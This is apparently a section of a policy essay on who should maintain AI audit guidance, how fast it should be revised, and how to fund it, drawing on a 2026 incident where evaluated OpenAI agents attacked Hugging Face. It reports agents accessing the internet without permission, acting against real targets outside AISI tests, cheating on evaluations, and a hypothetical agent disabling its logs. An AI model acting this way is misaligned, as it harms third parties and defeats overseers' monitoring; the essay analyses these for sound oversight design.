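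If time horizons double every four months, a steward that took as long to revise its guidance as the IAASB takes to make a narrow amendment would publish after time horizons had grown 8 to 23 times. That figure measures how much the guidance is exposed to change, but not how much of it becomes wrong. A test can stop being useful after one doubling, but a ban on auditors owning the developer's shares would be just as sound after nine doublings.

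For a test with a known limit, the steward can estimate the time left:

months left = doubling time × log₂(limit / current level)

If a suite can measure time horizons up to 20 hours and the best model is at five hours, two doublings remain. The steward has eight months if horizons double every four months, six at the fastest rate in the table and 16 at the slowest.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is a useful test of the delay model because many of its dates are public. The dates up to 26 August come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

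| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents accessing the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
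| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report; METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, publish an independent one |
| 1 October | AISI announces changes to its own evaluations |
| 16 October | Three US agencies publish ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation |
| 12 November | Australia publishes guidance on securing AI test environments |

Detection took about eight weeks, from the first signs in late May to 20 July. The independent report took another five weeks, and the US practices came out seven weeks after that. Over the total of about 20 weeks, time horizons would slightly more than double if they doubled every four months.

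However, the US agencies had started before the attack. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that their work built on a NIST workshop in May and responded to a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The agencies published 15 months after that recommendation. The incident may have made the work more urgent, but they would probably have published something anyway.

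None of these documents is an audit standard. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the US practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. They recommend independent external auditors and could become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, but they don't define what counts as an audit finding. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. By mid-November nobody appeared to have revised a published standard for AI auditors, such as AEF-1, because of the attack.

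The clearest change in practice followed a different incident, at AISI itself. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI cyber evaluation between 25 and 28 July, an agent acted against real targets outside the test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), then tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It announced that it could resume most of the work 65 days after the incident.

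AISI's evaluation began four days after OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. An alert issued ten working days after OpenAI's statement would have come out on 4 August, a week too late for AISI. A one-day notice would have come out on 22 July, three days before the evaluation started. The earlier notice might not have changed anything, since AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and the circumstances differed.

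### The argument that revision cannot keep up

A steward can speed up its procedures and still lack what it needs to revise guidance well, because evidence is thin and experts are scarce. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems after release, and recorded repeated calls for guidance on basic methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. The same few organisations often do several jobs. METR, for example, maintains the time-horizon suite, reviews companies' risk reports and helped investigate the July attack.

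Companies also keep findings secret or discover them late. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and estimates the real number at over 80. One incident went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI told Australia about another after 84 days. The estimate is the executive's own tally, but the disclosed delays alone are long enough to make quick drafting much less useful.

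Finally, publishing a test can shorten the time it stays useful, because its tasks may enter the training data of the next models. If these points are right, a steward that revised its guidance faster would mostly publish weak advice more often.

One reply is that only some items change quickly, so a small group of experts can concentrate on those. This reply has the best evidence, though it comes from other fields. Many NICE recommendations stay current for a long time, and the list of tactics in ATLAS has been stable. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI audits, with periodic deep assessments of slow-moving subjects such as governance, reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Nobody has yet measured how long AI audit recommendations last. Concentrating on the fast-changing items also saves only some of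 the work, because they include the tests and thresholds that determine many findings.

A steward can also tie revisions to capability instead of the calendar. Suppose it needs six months to replace the test suite that has a 20-hour limit. At the four-month doubling rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2.8 in that period, so the steward should start when the best model's time horizon reaches about seven hours. If time horizons double every three months, it should start at five hours.

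The arithmetic is sound, but no steward seems to have tested such a trigger, and METR's experience suggests leaving a wide margin. In November 2025, METR projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February, although that was measured on a newer version of the test suite. A capability trigger also needs a reliable measurement. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A steward should therefore also check its fast-changing items at each major model release, whatever the measurements show.

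AI could also help with surveillance, the search for new evidence. Language models did well in the medical screening tests described earlier, but there is no comparable result for evidence about AI systems, which is often in incident reports or company documents. A steward that used a model to assess evidence about that same model would also have a conflict of interest to manage. The US practices recommend that investigators verify key facts with people and cross-check them using models from a different family, which would be a sensible rule for stewards too.

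AI surveillance can't find what companies don't disclose. The July incident is somewhat encouraging because OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to METR and Redwood, which published their report 36 days after OpenAI took responsibility. But OpenAI asked for the investigation and limited it to 7–13 July, which left out the warning signs of May and June. Under the US practices, companies are asked to share near-misses with the government voluntarily, and it's too early to know whether they will.

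The usual way to keep tests out of training data is to make them private. In July, NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on data hidden from developers. Hiding the data protects the tasks but makes them harder for outsiders to check.

The pessimistic argument is therefore strongest against a process that requires a long consultation for every change. A steward that reserved long consultations for independence rules, and used alerts and small revisions for tests, would have a reasonable chance of keeping up. Its longest remaining delay would probably be detection, which depends on the companies.

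### Four measures of a revision process

A steward could publish four figures each year, so that outsiders can judge whether its process works.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay | Days from the first evidence of a problem to publication, and separately to use in audits | Leaving out findings that are still waiting |
| Share overdue | Items past their review date as a share of all items in force | Setting review dates far in the future |
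| Reversals | Changes that the steward undoes within a year without important new evidence | Keeping a bad change to avoid admitting a mistake |
| Missed failures | Known failures that the guidance in force would not have led an auditor to look for | Hindsight |

The median delay should include findings that are still open, because otherwise a steward could improve its figure by ignoring the difficult ones. Suppose a steward receives ten findings and deals with six of them, in 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 days. The other four are still open after more than 100 days. The median is 45 days for the six finished cases, but 65 days for all ten.

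The share of items overdue for review is easy to check if each item carries the review dates described earlier. The steward should report it separately for fast-changing items, because a manual with 5% of its items overdue may be in good condition, or the overdue items may be the tests that auditors use most.

WHO's change of advice on remdesivir was not a reversal in this sense, because WHO had new trial results when it made the change. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro would count as one, because the benchmark already contained the faulty tasks when OpenAI recommended it.

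Missed failures are the most important measure and the hardest to calculate. The steward could take 20 failures that became public in the past year, give auditors the edition in force just before each one, and ask them to list what that edition required them to examine. To limit hindsight bias, the steward should choose auditors who don't know the cases well and describe the failures only after they have written their lists. The US practices recommend a similar exercise for technical controls, in which a developer replays an incident to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

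If the guidance would have missed six of the 20 failures, the steward should find out whether it had no rule on the subject, had a rule that was too vague, or was revised too late. Faster publication would help only with late revisions. The 30% miss rate would be a rough estimate, because a sample of 20 gives a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. The true rate would probably be higher, because the sample contains only failures that somebody discovered and disclosed.

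### When revision is too fast

A steward can also shorten its delay too much. The clearest sign is that reversals rise as the delay falls, which suggests that the steward is acting on evidence it hasn't checked. Another sign is that auditors trained on the same edition disagree more about the same system, perhaps because they had too little time to learn the new procedures.

How quickly auditors can adopt new editions limits how often it is worth publishing them. If auditors need three months to adopt an edition and the steward publishes one every month, the auditors are always about three editions behind. Publishing more often would then add training costs without getting new advice into audits much sooner. The steward can check for this lag by recording which edition each audit report cites.

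The steward can also apply each new edition to a few completed audits. If an edition changes no finding and would not have led the auditors to examine anything new, it could probably have waited. If several editions in a row have so little effect, the steward should publish ordinary changes less often and use alerts for urgent ones.

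## Choosing who maintains the guidance and who pays

AI auditing has no single steward that could publish such figures or be held accountable for them. Several organisations maintain parts of the guidance, on different schedules and with different funders. Choosing between them is easier if the steward's work is first split into separate jobs, because few organisations would be good at all of them.

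### Five jobs

Someone has to collect evidence, edit the guidance, approve it, host the private tests and hear complaints.

Collecting evidence is the easiest job to share. Several searchers will probably find more evidence than one searcher would, as the searches for long COVID trials showed. They need a shared record of who supplied what, or they will repeat each other's work, as NIST and CISA did with software flaws.

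Several bodies can also host private tests, for example one for biology and another for hacking. But each test should have only one host, because every extra copy could leak. The host runs the test and gives the auditor the scores. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on the inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding "canary" data, which can later reveal whether a model trained on the test.

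One accountable body should approve the guidance. If two organisations could each approve their own threshold for dangerous hacking ability, developers would cite the one that was easier to meet. Many people can draft the text, but one editor has to keep the terms and numbering consistent, and that editor should work for the approving body.

Complaints about the panel's decisions should go to someone outside the panel, for example when a developer considers a threshold unfair or an auditor thinks the panel ignored evidence. Simple reports of a broken task can still go straight to the editor.

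### What a steward needs

Seven criteria matter most:

- expertise, including staff who can build a test and find its faults
- independence from developers and from audit firms
- access to findings that companies don't publish
- stable money, promised for several years
- legal standing, so that a law or contract can rely on the guidance
- speed
- openness about the guidance, the reasons for it and the funders.

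Two of these criteria, expertise and independence, are hard to combine because few people have both technical and governance knowledge, and developers often hire them away. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) describes this shortage. A steward that refused to employ anyone from a developer would exclude many of the people who understand the systems. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit work.

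Audit firms have expertise too, but they stand to gain from criteria that take many paid hours to check or that their own software already covers.

Developers can afford to fund the guidance, but they also have the strongest reason to influence it. Access conflicts with openness because a company might share a finding only if nobody publishes it. Guidance usually needs consultation to gain legal standing, and consultation takes time. Splitting the five jobs among separate bodies eases some of these conflicts, since one body can hold confidential reports while another publishes everything it writes.

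### Can a professional body do it?

The most obvious candidate is the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA). Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported at the IAAA's launch that the group planned a code of conduct, training and eventually a certificate. The IAAA is a non-profit, and the founders listed in Civic Tech Field Guide's *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)* (2024) include Gemma Galdon-Clavell and Shea Brown, who both run companies that audit AI systems.

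The association has since produced an Audit Body of Knowledge, a written account of what AI auditors should know. According to A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), Patrick Sullivan leads the working group that created the Body of Knowledge. Sullivan is a vice-president at A-LIGN, which sells audits and certification.

That group met other specialists in Seville in June 2025. The resulting declaration lists what the occupation lacks, including consistent terms, professional standards, agreed qualifications, and accepted methods and benchmarks. The signatories promised to define the skills auditors need, to follow existing standards where they apply, and to involve the communities that AI systems affect. Their first joint task was to define and test "minimum viable audit" frameworks for different uses of AI.

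The declaration is a statement of intent. It includes no revision schedule and names no maintainer or funder, so it is unclear who would correct the Body of Knowledge when a method stopped working.

Professional bodies can revise their guidance fairly often. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said it would review its body of knowledge for AI governance every six months. But that document also defines what its certification exam covers, and frequent changes to an exam outdate courses and textbooks. A professional body therefore has a reason to keep its text stable even when the evidence changes.

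A professional association may also have a reason to limit who can enter the occupation. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers its Advanced in AI Audit credential only to people who already hold one of several listed credentials, according to *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA*. This gives some assurance that candidates know how to audit, but it excludes a machine-learning researcher who has spent years testing models and has no audit qualification.

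A professional body should probably write the slow-changing parts of the body of knowledge, such as ethics, evidence and audit planning. For thresholds and test methods, it could refer to a separate manual and teach students to find the current edition. Auditors could then pass an exam without memorising tests that the steward has withdrawn.

ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit criteria with the help of volunteers. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) describes a pool of more than 1,500 contributors. According to its *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, contributors normally donate their time, and ForHumanity licenses the resulting rules to auditors and consultants. Volunteers keep the cost of writing low, but they may not be available in the week when a test fails.

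The manual's licence would also be a problem if ForHumanity closed. It lets people share the text for non-commercial purposes but not publish altered versions. This prevents someone from passing off a weakened manual as the original, but it means nobody could publish a corrected edition without permission from whoever then held the rights.

### Think tanks, government institutes and standards bodies

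AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage co-founded, wants to develop standards and encourage audits without becoming a large audit firm itself, though it plans some pilot projects. Its proposed "gold standard" would add detail that AEF-1 lacks, such as when an auditor should see information about a model's training and whether they should work on the developer's premises or on a company laptop.

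In January 2026, Kahn reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage writes that no donor provides most of the money. But one donor is an insurance company that writes its own AI standards, and several developers have offered AVERI free use of their models. This access is useful for research, but if an organization that maintains audit guidance came to depend on it, developers could withdraw it after a decision they disliked. AVERI also cannot make anyone follow its standards, and relies on what Brundage calls "soft pressure".

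MITRE has the most relevant editorial experience, because it already publishes versioned catalogues that thousands of defenders use. Its main weakness is that it depends on a few sponsors, as the near-closure of CVE showed. It would also need people who can judge AI tests, which is different work from recording attacks.

Government institutes have better access. The UK's AISI tests some models before release and maintains Inspect, the harness METR now uses. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also tests developers' models under voluntary agreements. If either wrote the audit criteria alone, it would be judging methods it uses.

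NIST has tried to speed up formal standards with "zero drafts". Its staff collect comments, write an early text and pass it to a standards body, which follows its usual procedure. An audit steward could do the same with stable rules that deserve international approval. The method saves time at the start but doesn't shorten the standards body's voting.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals for federal law that would give CAISI different roles. Anthropic's proposal and another called GAAIA would have CAISI decide which safety outcomes a model must achieve, while OpenAI's would have it set only the audit method. Fathom prefers the first approach because a method doesn't define how safe is safe enough. That's a good argument for having a public authority decide how much risk is acceptable, but the authority doesn't also have to maintain every test used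 to measure that risk.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the best organization to maintain rules that should change slowly. One example is ISO/IEC 42006, its standard for certifiers of AI management systems. A joint committee on AI published the first edition in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It adds AI requirements to an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems.

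Accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, are already using ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's national accreditation board, turns the standard's clauses into questions. Some of these clauses should stay useful for years. Under one, certifiers can run public courses on AI management without creating a conflict of interest if they provide only generic, publicly available information. Another allows preparatory visits only to settle the scope of the audit and find out whether the client is ready.

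ISO's procedure would be a poor fit for an attack test that changes every month. ISO also charges for its documents, which limits openness. The 42006 standard, for example, costs 159 Swiss francs.

The Frontier Model Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They fund the Forum, know about problems that outsiders haven't seen, and can agree on a technical report without a public vote. But if the Forum maintained the guidance, the companies under audit would be writing the criteria.

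| Candidate | What it maintains | How often it revises | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAAA | Audit Body of Knowledge | No schedule in the Seville Declaration | None named in the declaration |
| ISACA | AI audit credential and exam | Every 3–5 years for its older audit exam | Members and exam candidates |
| AVERI | Research and proposals; helped write AEF-1 | As projects finish | Foundations, individuals and companies |
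| MITRE | ATT&CK and ATLAS | Every six months; every month | Mostly the US government |
| CAISI and NIST | Test guidance and draft standards | Irregularly | US government |
| UK AISI | Inspect and its own evaluations | Frequent software updates | UK government |
| ISO | ISO/IEC 42006 | Review at least every five years | National members and sales |
| Frontier Model Forum | Technical reports | As members agree | AI companies |

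### What California removed from its law

California came close to creating a public body to maintain AI audit standards. In June 2026, its SB 813 proposed a seven-member commission to write them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the members would have included two people from AI businesses, an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, the attorney general and the head of the state's accountancy board. The commission would have reviewed each standard at least once a year and published the date of its latest revision.

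The governor signed a different version on 9 September. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed the commission and gave a smaller set of duties to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must set criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). It must review the criteria "regularly", but the law sets no fixed interval.

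According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency won't write a common audit manual. Applicants must report any changes in their funding and governance every year. They may take money from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard the agency has identified is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

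This is still useful, because the agency can suspend an organisation for conflicts of interest or poor records. But two IVOs could test the same model with different methods, so the law doesn't remove the need for shared guidance. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and those groups could identify common standards.

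### Four ways to govern the work

Putting **one public body** in charge makes it clear who is responsible. A government can fund the guidance, give it legal force and require companies to share findings. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a version for the EU, with a vetted group of independent researchers maintaining evaluation standards inside the institutions that the AI Act created. The researchers would supply expertise that a ministry may lack.

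When a government maintains the guidance, the most common failure is that work stops or changes direction after a political or budget change. A new minister may want weaker criteria, or a lapsed contract may leave a backlog, as it did at the National Vulnerability Database. Fixed terms for the researchers, published deadlines and a multi-year budget would reduce the risk. Other countries could still distrust guidance that one government controls.

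**A standards board with separate oversight** divides power between a board that writes the guidance and a body that oversees the board, as the IAASB and the Public Interest Oversight Board do in financial auditing. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI needs boards of this kind because current approaches to auditing standards are insufficient and can be actively harmful.

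*Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on the PCAOB's experience to propose a board that would also monitor the auditors. The board could make companies change auditors periodically, discipline auditors who break the rules, and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body like the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the freedom to move as fast as a private company. These aims could easily conflict. They distinguish durable goals from changing practices, which suggests a solution where governments approve the goals and the body revises the tests itself.

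Such a board can fail if the occupation it regulates gains control of it, or if it moves important decisions into informal guidance that its overseer doesn't check. Brundage and colleagues would prevent the occupation from gaining control by giving many seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, and by letting several governments appoint and remove members. The overseer could prevent the misuse of informal guidance by examining a sample of alerts and test changes after publication, which wouldn't delay them.

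**A federation with a small central editor** lets specialists maintain the guidance they know best. CVE works roughly this way, with hundreds of organisations numbering security flaws under common rules. For AI audits, a biology laboratory could maintain the biological tests, and MITRE could maintain the catalogue of attacks. If one member left, the others could keep maintaining their parts.

Sharing the work among members can leave it unclear who is responsible for what. They may all assume that someone else is checking how agents behave in groups, or two of them may publish conflicting advice. The central editor therefore needs a public list that names one owner for every recommendation, and the power to reassign an item when its review is overdue. An open licence would allow someone else to take over the text.

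**An industry consortium** can be the fastest and best-funded maintainer. Card companies founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains a standard that shops and banks follow because their contracts require it. AI companies could similarly make audits a condition of selling to one another.

A consortium's members are unlikely to approve a test that they expect to fail. They could block it without rejecting it by repeatedly asking for more research. The consortium could publish every rejected proposal with its reasons and give outsiders a majority of the votes, but an outside majority would make it similar to the standards board described above. AI companies would be more useful providing evidence and money than making the final decision.

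### Using findings that companies keep secret

A steward often needs to warn auditors about something a company won't publish. Aviation has handled a similar problem since the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood their approach instructions and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

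The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system in 1975, but many pilots didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA has run the system since 1976, mostly with FAA money.

A pilot sends NASA a report with contact details. Analysts can call the pilot with questions, and they remove everything that identifies the pilot or airline before adding the report to a public database. If a report describes an urgent danger, NASA alerts people who can correct it. Under the US regulation 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually also avoid a penalty for the violation itself.

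In AI, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is better than each company keeping its own list, but independent auditors are outside the group, so the arrangement has the same limitation as United's internal warning.

An audit steward could use a neutral office with no power to punish developers. Suppose a company reports that one of its agents has learned to switch off its activity logs. The office checks the evidence and privately asks other developers whether they have seen anything similar. It then publishes a short notice in which it describes the problem and tells auditors to compare the logs with a second record that the agent can't change. The office doesn't name the company or explain how the agent switched off the logs.

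Auditors would be a second source. Their contracts could allow them to report faults in a method without revealing a client's secrets. Anthropic's proposed rules for independent evaluators, which the Assembly committee quotes, are similar. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture, but would otherwise be mostly free to publish their concerns.

Anonymity is harder to protect in AI than in aviation because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few leading AI developers, so readers may guess which one had the problem. The office could wait until two companies report the same problem, but the delay might leave auditors exposed to a serious risk. For urgent dangers, it should publish without waiting and tell companies in advance that it can't guarantee anonymity.

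Secret evidence also makes guidance harder to challenge. A recommendation that depends on it should carry a label such as "based on two non-public reports, checked by three panel members", and the panel should look for public confirmation within a year. Reporting is voluntary, so a company with ten reports may just be more honest than one with none, and the number of reports can't show how common a fault is.

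### One division of the work, with a budget

The best arrangement is probably a standards board with separate oversight, supported by a federation that collects evidence and runs tests. The costs below are illustrative and assume $500,000 a year per full-time employee, including overheads. That is slightly more than the roughly $464,000 implied by AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 people over two years.

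| Job | Who could do it | Full-time staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | A board of 15 part-time members, with one secretary | 1 | $0.8 million |
| Editing | The board's own office | 6 | $3 million |
| Collecting evidence | Universities and MITRE, under contract | 4 | $2 million |
| Hosting private tests | CAISI, the UK's AISI and a non-profit laboratory | 8 | $6 million, including $2 million for computing |
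| Receiving confidential reports | A neutral office outside the regulators | 3 | $1.5 million |
| Hearing complaints | An office under the oversight body | 2 | $1 million |
| **Total** | | **24** | **$14.3 million** |

The board members would each work 20 days a year for $1,000 a day. ISO would keep the rules for certifiers, and professional bodies would teach the guidance and examine auditors on it. Neither would need money from this budget.

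The total would pay for about 14 audits at $1 million each, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their second assurance level. The complaints office may be too small. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2025) records an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for a state programme to enrol AI auditors and take public reports of misconduct. The office in the table is meant to hear only complaints about the guidance, but it would soon receive complaints about auditors too.

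A central fund could pay for all this. *Outsider Oversight* suggests such a fund as one way to pay auditors without letting companies choose and pay their own, and it would work for guidance too. The PCAOB is funded in a similar way, since a 2002 law makes listed companies pay it an annual fee based on their size.

Suppose six developers together pay half the budget, three governments pay 30%, and foundations and insurers pay the remaining 20%. Each developer would then pay about $1.2 million and each government about $1.4 million. The steward also builds up a reserve of six months' spending, about $7.2 million.

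### If a funder leaves

If one government stopped paying, the reserve could cover the gap for five years. That is plenty of time to find another funder, so no single payer could threaten to close the office.

Losing all the developers at once would do much more harm than losing one. They might all object to the same threshold and leave, so a limit on each company's share gives little protection. The steward would lose half its income, and the reserve would last only a year.

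After that it would have about $7.2 million a year. The board, its editors, the confidential office and the complaints office cost $6.3 million, leaving less than $1 million for evidence and private tests, which had cost $8 million. The steward could still correct its manual and send alerts, but most private tests would stop unless the government institutes paid for their own. A compulsory fee would prevent this. Until a legislature passes one, the contracts with developers should require two years' notice.

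The steward should also deposit the full text of the guidance, its change records and its mailing list with another organisation. If all other arrangements failed, that organisation could at least mark the guidance as unmaintained.

### If a developer objects

Suppose the board plans to lower the score at which a model counts as dangerously good at hacking. A developer whose next model would exceed the new limit asks for a six-month delay. It threatens to withhold its $1.2 million and to stop giving the test hosts early access to its models.

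The developer could be right about the evidence, so the board should read its objection. The editors would publish the objection beside the others after removing any trade secrets. Board members who own shares in the developer, or worked for it in the past two years, would not vote. If the developer appealed, the complaints office would have 30 days to decide whether the board had followed its procedure and considered the evidence. The office could send the decision back to the board but couldn't set a different limit.

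Threatening to withdraw its payment would give the developer little leverage, because the payment is only 8% of the budget and the developer would have to give two years' notice. Offering the chief editor a job might work better. A two-year cooling-off period would make such an offer harder to use, but the steward would have to pay enough for people to accept that restriction.

Losing access to the developer's newest models would do the most damage, because the hosts couldn't tell whether the hacking tests still worked on them, and no reserve fund can replace that information. The steward could announce that the developer had withdrawn and tell auditors to treat the tests as unchecked for that developer's models. Customers and insurers might then demand an explanation. If they didn't, only a law or a binding contract could restore access.
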